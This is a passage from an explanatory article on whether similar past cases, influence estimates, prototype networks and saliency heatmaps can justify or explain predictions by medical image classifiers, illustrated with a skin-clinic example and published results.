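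Conformal prediction guarantees a success rate averaged over all patients. Suppose the clinic wants 95% of its lists to contain the true diagnosis, and its next 1,000 patients are 900 adults and 100 children. If the lists are right for 873 adults (97%) and 77 children (77%), they are right for 950 patients, and the clinic has met its target. A child's parents would be wrong to read the guarantee as a 95% chance that their child's list contains the true diagnosis.

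The clinic could calibrate the method separately for children if it had enough cases from children. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate in a group is below 5%, it would need 59 cases with no errors. With 20 error-free cases, it could only show that the rate is below 14%. The clinic would also have to know that the group matters, which is difficult when subgroups are hidden.

Making the groups ever smaller does not produce a guarantee for each patient. No past patient is exactly like the new one, so the archive has no direct record of how often the method is right for such a patient. Records of similar patients can be used to estimate this only if similar patients have similar outcomes, which is one of the assumptions the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. Schmaltz notes that methods that assume nothing about the shape of the data can offer only approximate versions of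 a guarantee for each patient. Gogulapati (2026) writes in *ShiftGuard* that a related method's guarantee covers an error rate in a population and does not apply to individual images or to arbitrary distribution shift.

Even the average guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift, because the old and new cases are not exchangeable. Suppose the clinic sets its nonconformity cutoff so that the true diagnosis scores above it for 5% of calibration lesions. If lesions from a new hospital fit the archive less well, the true diagnosis might score above the same cutoff for 30% of them, and the list would omit it in those cases.

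Adjustments made at one hospital system can also make networks more confident in their wrong predictions at another. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks to detect two conditions on chest X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on X-rays from another. AUC fell from 0.91–0.94 to 0.81–0.86. They had also rescaled the networks' scores to make the predicted probabilities more accurate at the first system, where the networks were underconfident. At the second system, this raised the average confidence of wrong predictions for both networks and both conditions, in one case from 72% to 76%. The network that was better at detecting pneumothorax at the first system was the worse of the two at the second, although the test at the first system used only 202 images.

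### Comparisons with softmax and ensembles

Even if strong support does not prove that a prediction is right, weak support might still be the best available warning that a prediction is wrong. The obvious alternative is the softmax probability, which requires no extra computation.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) criticized many studies for testing whether a score flags unfamiliar inputs when their stated aim was to catch wrong answers. Such a test penalizes a score for accepting an unfamiliar image that the network classified correctly, and rewards it for accepting a familiar image that the network misclassified.

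Jaeger and colleagues compared scores on six image datasets. They measured the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all possible thresholds. Softmax, or softmax averaged over several slightly varied runs of the network, was best or close to best on familiar images and on most kinds of shift. They tested the distance to each class's cloud of embeddings, but not a neighbour score. On tissue slides from a new hospital, the average error rate was 6.3% with softmax and 9.5% with distance. Distance did better on some inputs from classes absent from training. When they left some digits out of the training data, for example, the rate was 14.7% with softmax and 12.4% with distance.

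They also found that ordinary computer arithmetic can make softmax look worse than it is. Computers round probabilities very close to 1 up to exactly 1, which erases the ranking among the most confident predictions. For one network, softmax's AUC for telling right predictions from wrong ones rose from 0.86 to 0.95 with more precise arithmetic. When a neighbour score beats softmax by a few points, the difference may therefore come only from rounding.

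The most relevant medical comparison is *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022), which tested nine scores on six datasets, including X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. One of them, the Trust Score, which is based on distances to the nearest cases, did well on some datasets but much worse than softmax on pneumonia X-rays and images of kidney cells. In both of those datasets, the embeddings of different classes overlapped more, so the nearest case indicated the diagnosis less reliably.

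Bernhardt and colleagues also tested ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. Ensembles of three were more accurate than single networks, but not consistently better at detecting errors. No score beat softmax consistently, and the result was the same with two other network designs. When the team set the scores to reject 20% of correct predictions, all of them, including softmax, still missed a large share of the errors on most datasets.

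Every score becomes less reliable when new cases differ from the training data. Bungert and colleagues compared scores on four biomedical tasks, but did not test any based on neighbours. None of the published alternatives reliably beat softmax, though averaging softmax over varied runs improved it overall. The average error rate among accepted predictions was 0.5% on familiar skin images and 49% on two types of lesion, one benign and one malignant, that they had left out of the training data.

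Newer results point the same way. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested 20 scores on everyday photographs under many kinds of shift. The table shows the AUC for telling right predictions from wrong ones, for three of their networks:

| Network | Softmax | Trust Score | Distance to *k*-th neighbour | Shin and Kim's combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.826 | 0.494 | 0.855 |
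| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.836 | 0.525 | 0.858 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.807 | 0.684 | 0.841 |

For two of the networks, the distance to the *k*-th neighbour was hardly better than guessing. Shin and Kim attribute this to distances between embeddings mostly reflecting how well the classes are separated, which the softmax probability already captures. They therefore removed the directions in which the embeddings vary most, measured the distance to neighbours of the predicted class in what remained, and combined the result with softmax. This matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 tests, but the gains were small, and largest where softmax was weakest. In a small test with one network, Gogulapati combined softmax with a cruder distance, to the average embedding of the predicted class, and the AUC fell from 0.92 with softmax alone to 0.88.

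The plain softmax baseline is thus usually at least as good as distance when the inputs are familiar and the neighbours come from the network's own last hidden layer. Distance is more useful when inputs may belong to entirely new classes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reaches a similar view of the literature and cites a medical benchmark under distribution shift in which no single score was always best. None of these comparisons tested the share of neighbours with the predicted label or the network's record on those neighbours, both of which a dermatologist would see.

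### Possible remedies

One response is to improve the statistics. *p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022), a successor to Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, describes the original's uncertainty estimates as "not statistically well-founded". Papernot, who co-invented the original, also worked on the successor. The new method abstains unless a statistical test shows that one class is significantly closer than the others, and it rejects inputs too far from the predicted class. This deals with inputs that are far from past cases, but a test on distances cannot detect a difference that the embedding does not preserve.

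Another option is to search with a separate embedding, so that the network's mistakes do not affect the search. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) uses a second image model in this way to detect errors. However, the second model needs to have different flaws, and the pathology models that grouped images by hospital were general-purpose models of the kind a clinic might choose. Correcting these models is difficult. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a study of 20 pathology models in which standardising the stain colours and adjusting the embeddings did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between hospitals. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) instead tries further training on ten models.

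Checking subgroups can expose a shortcut without changing the network. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined why a network detected pneumothorax better in one sex than the other. The gap was no longer significant when the researchers balanced the data for chest drains, which suggests that the drains had caused much of it. A clinic could apply this check to a single prediction by repeating the search among cases from other hospitals, or among lesions without pen marks. If the support disappears, it probably depended on the hospital or the pen marks.

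Such checks require someone to suspect the right feature. Clustering can help find candidates, but it is unreliable. It separated the X-rays with drains from those without, but it worked less well on the bone and joint X-rays, where Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found degenerative disease in 12% of patients in the cluster with many errors and 8% in the cluster with few.

The clinic could also recalibrate the network's confidence by local density, meaning how closely packed the stored cases are around the new one. Suppose the network gave 1,000 held-out lesions a softmax probability of about 95%. It classified 784 of the 800 lesions in dense regions correctly (98%), but only 150 of the 200 in sparse regions (75%). The screen could then show 98% or 75% depending on where the new lesion falls. The correction is least certain in the sparsest regions, where there are few held-out cases to estimate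 it from. It also cannot help with the malignant lesions that Bungert and colleagues found deep in the benign cluster. If that region is dense, the correction could raise the confidence shown for the wrong diagnosis.

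## Do similar cases show how the network reached its decision?

The network computes its answer from the photograph and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted. It doesn't use the skin clinic's archive, so if the clinic deleted the archive, the network would still classify the same photograph as melanoma with a probability of 95%.

The thousands of lesions in the training set affected the prediction by helping to set the network's parameters. But the search for similar cases selects lesions by how close their embeddings are to the new lesion's, not by how much they influenced the parameters.

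The neighbours can still help a dermatologist form a hypothesis about what affected the prediction. The network's final scores depend only on the numbers in the last hidden layer, so lesions with nearly the same embedding there get nearly the same scores. If most of the 50 neighbours have pen marks, the ink may have affected the prediction. She can test this by erasing the ink from the new photograph and running the network again. A large drop in the probability of melanoma would show that the ink mattered, which the neighbours alone cannot show.

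Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the prediction. Hanawa and colleagues treat their randomisation test as a minimum requirement for faithfulness, and neighbours found at the last hidden layer pass it. Passing the test shows that the choice of neighbours depends on the network, but does not show that those neighbours influenced the prediction.

### Influence functions

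Retraining the network without each case in turn would show which training cases mattered most to a prediction, but it takes too long. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapted a method from statistics that estimates each case's effect without retraining.

The estimate concerns the network's loss on the new case, a number that is higher the worse the prediction fits the label. If there are *n* training cases, removing case *i* changes this loss by roughly

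$$\Delta L \approx \frac{1}{n}\; g_{\text{new}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for the training case and $g_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient for the new case. Each gradient describes how the loss on that case responds to a small change in each parameter. The Hessian matrix *H* describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the current parameters. With a single parameter, the formula multiplies the two gradients and divides by the curvature and by *n*. Gradients of 2 and 3, a curvature of 4 and 1,000 training cases would give a change of 0.0015. A positive result means removing the training case would make the prediction fit worse, so the case helped.

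Koh and Liang give two reasons why a ranking by influence differs from a ranking by distance. First, training cases that the network still fits badly have large gradients and therefore more influence. A typical melanoma that the network already classifies with near certainty has almost no influence, even if it is the new lesion's nearest neighbour. Second, the Hessian measures how strongly the remaining training cases resist a change in the parameters, so a case has more influence if it pushes the parameters in a direction that few other cases constrain.

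An influential training case can also support a prediction that differs from its own label. Koh and Liang trained two models to tell dogs from fish, using 900 training images of each. The first was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, which behaved much like a vote among similar training images. Fish that resembled the test image mostly helped it recognise the fish, and dogs mostly hurt. The second was a neural network in which they trained only the top layer. Some of the images that most helped it recognise the same fish were dogs. The network represented these dogs very differently from the fish, so a search for similar cases would be very unlikely to return them.

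Hanawa and colleagues found the same pattern more generally. The training case with the highest influence belonged to the predicted class only 37% of the time, compared with 88% for the nearest case at the last hidden layer. A dermatologist who asked why the network had predicted melanoma might therefore see a picture of a mole. The picture could correctly show how training shaped the prediction, but it would not support the diagnosis.

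Influence is most useful for finding the source of an error. Koh and Liang took hospital records of about 20,000 diabetic patients and removed 20 of the 24 children under ten, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. A simple classifier trained on these records misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The problem was less clear from the classifier's weights, because 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child.

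### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, split a prediction into contributions from individual training cases. They write the network's score for a class, before softmax, as a sum over the training set:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,(z_i \cdot z), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{y_i - p_i}{2\lambda n}$$

The embeddings $z$ of the new case and $z_i$ of the training case come from the last hidden layer, and their dot product measures similarity. The label $y_i$ is 1 if the training case belongs to the class and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the network's predicted probability that it does. λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights in the final layer. This version of $\alpha_i$ applies to networks trained in the usual way for softmax.

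Each contribution thus combines similarity with how badly the network fits the training case. The table shows three invented training lesions and their contributions to the melanoma score of a new lesion, leaving out the constant 2λ*n*:

| Training lesion | Dot product with new lesion | Network's probability of melanoma | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical melanoma | 10 | 0.999 | 0.01 |
| Unusual melanoma | 4 | 0.70 | 1.2 |
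| Mole | 5 | 0.40 | −2.0 |

The most similar lesion contributes least because the network had almost nothing left to learn from it. A hundred lesions like it would together contribute 1.0. The mole lowers the score, an effect Yeh and colleagues call inhibitory.

Inhibitory cases helped explain why one network mistook antelopes for deer. The network misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. The same four training images were among the most inhibitory for all 12. They showed antelopes together with other animals but were labeled as the other animal, such as "zebra" or "elephant". Training on them had taught the network to lower its antelope score for images that contained antelopes.

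The formula is exact only if training included the penalty and ran until the final layer's weights stopped changing. For an existing network, Yeh and colleagues refit the final layer to match the original outputs. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the new and original outputs was almost 1. The refit took about seven seconds. Scoring all the training cases for a new image then took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions.

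*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that representer points are fast because they use only the final layer. The method takes the embeddings as given, so it cannot show which training cases led the network to give pen-marked lesions similar embeddings. Poché and colleagues also cite an objection that the method explains a class more than an individual prediction. A few badly fitted melanomas with very large values of $\alpha_i$ can appear near the top of the list for many different lesions.

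### How stable are influence estimates?

In their original tests, Koh and Liang compared predicted changes in loss with the changes they measured after removing a training case and continuing training. For a network with only 2,616 parameters, the correlation was 0.86. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison with larger networks. The table shows how well the estimated ranking of the 40 most influential images matched the measured one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

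| Network | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

These figures are for the test image with the highest loss in each case. On ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15.

Basu and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the formula's assumptions. The formula treats the loss as a simple bowl around the current parameters, but the loss of a deep network has a much more complicated shape. The measured changes were also unreliable. On ImageNet, two more passes of training with every training image included changed the loss on one test image by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single training image.

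Defenders of influence functions dispute that the estimates should be judged against the effect of retraining. Poché and colleagues cite an argument by Bae and colleagues that the estimates approximate a different quantity and can still be useful for explanation. Roughly, this quantity is how the network would change if it fitted one case less well while its other predictions and its parameters stayed close to their present values. A high score could then identify a case that matters to the current network, even if a network retrained without that case would make the same prediction for other reasons.

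The ranking can also depend on chance, because training starts from random parameters and two networks trained on the same data can differ. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) trained small networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, changing only the random starting point, and compared the influence scores from pairs of networks. The average correlation was 0.02 for influence functions and 0.86 for representer points. It was only 0.04 when they measured influence directly by removing each case and retraining, so bad approximation cannot fully explain the low correlation for influence functions. The task was very easy, and removing one of 1,000 images probably changed so little that much of the ranking was noise.

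Stable scores are not necessarily better. Representer points and two simple comparisons of gradients gave the most stable scores but were the worst at finding training examples that K and Søgaard had deliberately corrupted. K and Søgaard recommend averaging influence over several states of the model, which improved both stability and detection.

Whether instability is a fault depends on what the clinic wants to know. *MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes between predicting how one specific model would have behaved with different data and predicting how a newly trained model would behave. A lesion in the training data could have strongly affected the clinic's current network but would hardly have affected one trained from another starting point. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore ask how the data affect the range of models that training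 could produce.

The MAGIC method traces a specific model's prediction back through every step of training to estimate how the prediction would respond to a change in each training example's weight. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes MAGIC's estimates of the effect of removing data as near-perfect. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) found this to be true only over short stretches of training. They trained small language models on arithmetic and web text, removed blocks of text and retrained. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.86 and 0.99 for stretches of 100 steps, but about 0.2 for a whole training run, which was not distinguishable from chance.

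Even the accurate rankings did not carry over to other runs. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed or the training settings, the rankings of individual blocks had a correlation of at most 0.09. The kinds of text that mattered were more consistent, with worked examples and basic arithmetic facts over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in every comparison. In the clinic, a finding that unusual melanomas shaped the network would probably still hold after retraining, but a list of the five most influential patients might change.

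Similarity also has this problem. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models for tables of data, reports stability scores across training runs of 0.85 for influence and 0.70 for similarity between embeddings. It also warns that two methods can each give reproducible rankings that differ from each other, because they define influence differently.

### Do the same cases go with the same prediction?

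Testing whether a case influenced training is expensive, so Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose simpler checks that need only predictions and explanations. The first, consistency, is the chance that another input with the same explanation also gets the same prediction:

$$\text{consistency}(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x)\,\big|\,e(x') = e(x)\big)$$

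Here *f* is the prediction and *e* is the explanation. Suppose the clinic explains each prediction by showing only the nearest archived lesion, and 100 new patients see the same melanoma. If the network classified 90 of their lesions as melanomas and ten as moles, consistency is 90% for each of the 90 and 10% for each of the ten, which averages 82%. The archived melanoma is therefore an incomplete explanation, because it does not show what led the network to separate the ten lesions it classified as moles from the rest.

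The second check, sufficiency, covers every input to which an explanation applies, including inputs that received a different explanation. The clinic might decide that an archived lesion applies as an explanation to any new lesion within a certain distance. If 200 new lesions lie within that distance of an archived melanoma and the network classifies 150 of them as melanomas, sufficiency is 75% for those 150.

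Long explanations are hard to check in this way. If the clinic shows 50 neighbours, hardly any two patients will get the same list, so there is almost nothing to compare. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that when every explanation is unique, no finite sample can distinguish a perfectly consistent method from one with a consistency of 50%. In one of their experiments, an explanation that highlighted every word of a film review received an estimated consistency of 0, although its true consistency was 1. They suggest grouping similar explanations, but the result then depends on how the clinic forms the groups.

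A low consistency score can rule an explanation out, but even a perfect score does not show that the explanation describes the network's computation. If the clinic showed the same textbook melanoma after every prediction of "melanoma" and the same textbook mole after every prediction of "mole", consistency would be 100%. Yet the pictures would only repeat the prediction, and could have nothing to do with how the network reached it.

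The scores also depend on the patients. When Dasgupta and colleagues split one dataset into two populations, a different explanation method had the highest consistency in each. A clinic that started treating children would have to repeat the checks.

### Rebuilding an embedding from past cases

A list of neighbours leaves open how much of the new case they account for. SimplEx, a method from *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021) by Crabbé and colleagues, answers this by rebuilding the new embedding as a mixture of stored ones. It chooses a weight for each stored case so that the mixture comes as close as possible to the new embedding:

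$$r = \min_{w}\Big\lVert z - \sum_{c} w_c z_c \Big\rVert, \qquad w_c \ge 0, \quad \sum_c w_c = 1$$

The remaining distance *r* is the residual, the part of the embedding that the stored cases cannot reproduce. Suppose the archive holds two melanomas with embeddings (4, 2) and (2, 4) and a mole at (0, 0). A new lesion at (3, 3) is half of each melanoma, so its residual is zero. For a lesion at (6, 6), the best mixture is again half of each melanoma, but the residual is 4.2. Both lesions get the same cases with the same weights, so only the residual shows that the archive represents the second one badly.

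If the embeddings come from the last hidden layer, the network's score for the new case is usually the same mixture of the past cases' scores. If the network gives the two melanomas scores of 4 and 2, the lesion at (3, 3) must then get a score of 3. The score of the lesion at (6, 6) can't be worked out this way, because the residual may have changed it.

The stored cases do not have to come from the training set. A doctor could choose patients she knows, which may make the comparison easier to understand. But patients who were not in the training set cannot have caused the network's prediction, and another doctor could choose different patients and get an equally exact mixture. SimplEx describes where the network placed the new lesion in terms of familiar ones. It also scores the individual features of each stored case to show which ones matter for the match.

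### Letting the neighbours decide

Another way to connect cases with a decision is to make the prediction from the cases. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, EBE-DNN, that takes embeddings from a trained network, finds the *k* nearest training cases by cosine similarity and predicts their most common label. With *k* = 10, each of the ten cases has a weight of one tenth and every other training case has zero weight. The weighted averaging classifier of Card and colleagues, by contrast, spreads its weights over the whole training set.

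Dong and colleagues tested the method with a ResNet18 network on handwritten digits, images of clothing and CIFAR-10. On the digits, the vote was more accurate than the network at every layer except one. On CIFAR-10, the vote roughly matched the network when the embeddings came from layer 16 or 19, but did much worse at layer 15, where the neighbours came from several classes. The number of neighbours mattered less than the layer. Because Dong and colleagues compared the layers on the test images, the results for the best layer may be slightly too favourable.

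The ten cases fully determine the vote, so they explain it faithfully, but they may not faithfully explain ResNet18's decision. Where the vote is more accurate than the network, the two must disagree on some images, and the cases cannot explain the network's answer on those images. A clinic that wanted the cases to explain its diagnosis faithfully would have to use the vote as the diagnosis.

Like the classifier of Card and colleagues, the vote does not explain the embedding. Dong and colleagues looked at the ten neighbours of a photograph of a cat and noticed similar fur patterns, round faces and triangular ears. They took this as a sign that the network used these features to classify the photograph. But the neighbours may also have shared something that nobody noticed, as with the pen marks.

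### Networks that compare parts of images

Prototype networks have the comparison built in and apply it to parts of an image. The best-known is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in 2019 in *This Looks Like That*, with bird species as the main example. Its prototypes are embeddings of small image patches. Poché and colleagues explain that the network learns these prototypes during training and also moves each one onto the embedding of a real patch from a training image, so that people can look at the patch.

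To classify a new image, ProtoPNet first converts it into a grid of embeddings, such as 7 × 7, with one for each patch. It measures the squared distance $d^2$ between every patch and every prototype and converts it into a similarity:

$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

The very small constant ε prevents division by zero. For each prototype, the network keeps only the similarity of the best-matching patch. For each class, it then multiplies these similarities by the learned weights connecting the prototypes to that class and adds up the results.

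Suppose a skin version had four prototypes, each with a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, and ε were 0.0001:

| Prototype | Squared distance to best patch | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma: ragged border | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Melanoma: blue-white area | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| Mole: even border | 4.0 | 0.22 |
| Mole: regular pigment pattern | 1.0 | 0.69 |

The melanoma score is 3.09 and the mole score is 0.91, which softmax turns into a probability of about 90% for melanoma. Without the ragged-border prototype, the melanoma score would fall to 0.69 and the diagnosis would change to "mole". This calculation can't be done with neighbours found after the prediction, because deleting one doesn't change the network's scores.

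Even so, the explanation covers only the last steps. An ordinary deep network still produces the patch embeddings, and the table doesn't show why it placed two patches close together. Each embedding can also contain information from far outside its patch, because the network's layers repeatedly combine neighbouring areas. A highlighted square on the border of a lesion may therefore match a prototype partly because of pen marks elsewhere in the photograph.

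IAIA-BL, a version for mammograms by Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), is designed to make the network compare medically relevant features. It classifies breast masses by their margins, which radiologists also use to judge how likely a mass is to be cancer. A spiculated margin, with lines radiating outwards, suggests cancer more strongly than a smooth one. Each prototype represents a type of margin, and the network estimates the risk of cancer from the margin scores.

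Radiologists had marked the areas that mattered in some of the training images. Training penalised the network when its prototypes responded to other areas, such as healthy tissue. Barnett and colleagues report that IAIA-BL classified margins as accurately as an ordinary network trained on the same data. The markings control which areas the network responds to, but they cannot guarantee that it responds to the lines around a mass rather than to something else in the same place. Researchers have since built a similar network for EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and tested it with clinicians.

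### Do matching patches look alike?

"This looks like that" is a persuasive explanation only if the two patches look alike to the reader. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that ProtoPNet's similarity scores can differ greatly from human judgement. When they added noise to a photograph of a bird, too faint for people to notice, a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's stomach. In another experiment, the scores depended on traces of JPEG compression that people could hardly see.

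When the network matches a head to a stomach, the user can see that the match is wrong and has reason to doubt the prediction. An ordinary network would not give this warning, which is an argument for prototype networks. The compression result is more worrying for a clinic. If one hospital compresses its images more than another, two patches might match because of compression while also showing similar borders. A dermatologist would then assume the borders were the reason for the match, and nothing on the screen would reveal the mistake.

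In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested four kinds of visual explanation for image classifiers with nearly 1,000 participants. These included ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. Participants tended to believe explained predictions even when they were wrong, and could not reliably use the explanations to tell right answers from wrong ones. They also judged the similarity of matched patches differently from the networks. Most participants were not experts in the subject of the images, so radiologists looking at mammograms might do better.

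One response is to explain why the network matched an image to a prototype. Poché and colleagues describe a method by Nauta and colleagues that changes one property of an image at a time, such as its hue or shape, and measures how much its similarity to the prototype falls. If changing a lesion's colour reduced the similarity score from 2.4 to 0.3 and changing its outline made no difference, the dermatologist would know that the match was not based on ragged borders. The method can test only the properties that someone has thought to vary, so it would reveal a match based on image compression only if compression were one of them.

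Another reply is to train the network's similarity to agree better with human vision. PIP-Net (Nauta et al., 2023) trains on pairs of altered copies of the same image and learns to assign corresponding patches to the same prototype. If the alterations change colour and brightness, the network learns to ignore those differences. This requires care in medicine, because the colour of a lesion can be a sign of disease. A network trained to ignore colour might miss a melanoma even though its matches look convincing.

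## How do past cases differ from feature attributions?

Suppose the skin network classifies a dark patch on a woman's calf as melanoma with a probability of 95%. The dermatologist's screen shows a feature attribution as a heatmap, which is brightest along the patch's ragged edge, where a dermatologist would also look. The screen also shows the 50 nearest past cases. The network classified all 50 as melanoma, but biopsies found melanoma in only 27.

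The heatmap shows which part of the photograph raised the melanoma score, while the past cases show how often the diagnosis was right for lesions that the network represents similarly. The heatmap may accurately show that the network reacted to the ragged edge, even if lesions with such edges are harmless moles almost half the time. In that case, the dermatologist has good reason to distrust the figure of 95%, but could not learn this from the heatmap.

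The reverse can happen with the next patient. The heatmap is brightest over a surgeon's pen marks, but 48 of the 50 nearest lesions were melanomas and the network classified them all as melanoma. The diagnosis is probably right, although ink is a bad reason for it. The heatmap helps the dermatologist see what the support depends on. If a new nurse marks every lesion before photographing it, the 48 melanomas are no longer good evidence about that nurse's patients.

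Software computes an attribution from the network and the input, often with a reference input. The computation does not use biopsy results, so even a perfect attribution cannot show how often the network is right. A doctor who uses an attribution to judge a diagnosis has to supply the medical knowledge, such as the fact that ink is not a sign of cancer.

### How software calculates an attribution

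The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how much a class score would change if one input, such as a pixel's brightness, changed slightly. Grad-CAM is coarser. In many image networks, the last stage of image processing produces small grids that each record where the network detected a certain pattern. Grad-CAM uses gradients to measure how much the melanoma score depends on each pattern, weights the grids accordingly, adds them up, and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph.

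Integrated Gradients compares the input *x* with a baseline *b*, often a black image. It moves from the baseline to the input in small steps, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It averages a feature's effect over every order in which the software could add the features. To leave a feature out, the software replaces it with values from other patients and averages the network's outputs. Suppose a simple network uses only a lesion's border and colour. It gives melanoma a probability of 10% with neither, 50% with the border alone, 30% with the colour alone and 95% with both. The border adds 40 points if it comes first and 65 if it comes second, so its SHAP value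 is the average, 52.5. The colour adds 20 or 45 points, so its value is 32.5. The two values sum to 85 points, the difference between 10% and 95%. Integrated Gradients also has this property, which researchers call completeness.

### Does the heatmap depend on the network?

An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines, can produce a picture much like a heatmap without using a network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed two checks. The first replaces the network's trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the heatmaps before and after. Hanawa and colleagues later adapted this check to test similarity measures. The second compares the network's heatmaps with those of a second network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot explain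 what the network learned.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its heatmaps did not change however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible in its heatmap after they had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the prediction soon bore no relation to the original pattern.

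The outline probably remained because the formula multiplies the gradient by the input, which contains the bird. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out this multiplication and found that Integrated Gradients and two variants of SHAP did respond to random parameters. According to *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), Yona and Greenfeld showed that the check's result also depends on the data, so it should not be the only basis for choosing a method.

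### Does the heatmap point to the right place?

Researchers can compare a heatmap with a radiologist's outline of the disease on an X-ray. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven attribution methods on ten findings this way. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew a second set to show how well radiologists agree. A heatmap scored a hit if its brightest point fell inside the reference outline.

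Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. In the preprint, its hit rate was 29% lower than the radiologists' on average, and 66% lower for lung lesions, which are often small. Good classification did not guarantee good localisation. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the network's AUC was 0.97 but the hit rate was 36%. On a stricter measure, which compares the overlap between whole areas, Grad-CAM did better than the radiologists on two of the ten findings but was about 27% worse on average.

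A miss does not show whether the heatmap or the network is at fault, as Saporta and colleagues acknowledge. *AttributionLab* (2023) notes more generally that a network may use different features from the ones people use. If a network recognises a collapsed lung by the chest drain, a faithful heatmap highlights the drain and is scored as a miss, while a heatmap that wrongly highlights the lung is scored as a hit.

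Another kind of test avoids human outlines by removing the brightest parts of the image first and measuring how fast the network's confidence falls. The result then depends on what "removing" means. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They either painted over parts of the scan or blocked those parts from the network's calculations. The table gives the area under the confidence curve for three of the methods and for removal in random order. Lower numbers are better:

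| Order of removal | Painted black | Blocked from the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |

With black paint, even the best methods hardly differed from random removal, probably because the painted scans looked so unlike real ones that the network's output meant little. Blocking showed clear differences between the methods. The network was right on only 57% of scans, so the ranking may not hold for more accurate networks.

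Heatmaps from models that read an image together with a written question have done worse. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, hid small squares of chest X-rays one at a time and measured how much hiding each one changed the model's answer. They compared these effects with heatmaps of the model's attention, the weights by which it combines information from different parts of its input. For three versions of the medical model MedGemma, the correlation was between −0.17 and −0.05, so bright areas tended to matter slightly less than the rest. On a second dataset, it was close to zero. The correlation was positive for another model, LLaVA-RAD, but that model gave the same answer without the image 99% of the time. Grad-CAM heatmaps for two ordinary X-ray classifiers matched radiologists' outlines better than shuffled heatmaps did, which suggests that this test of localisation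 was sound.

Given such results, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that anyone who publishes an attribution also report at least one sanity check, one measure of faithfulness and one measure of stability.

### Can an attribution predict what the network would do?

A positive SHAP or Integrated Gradients attribution for a lesion's diameter doesn't guarantee that the network would give a larger lesion a higher probability of melanoma, though people often read it that way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference can fail for these and all other methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity roughly means that if a network simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

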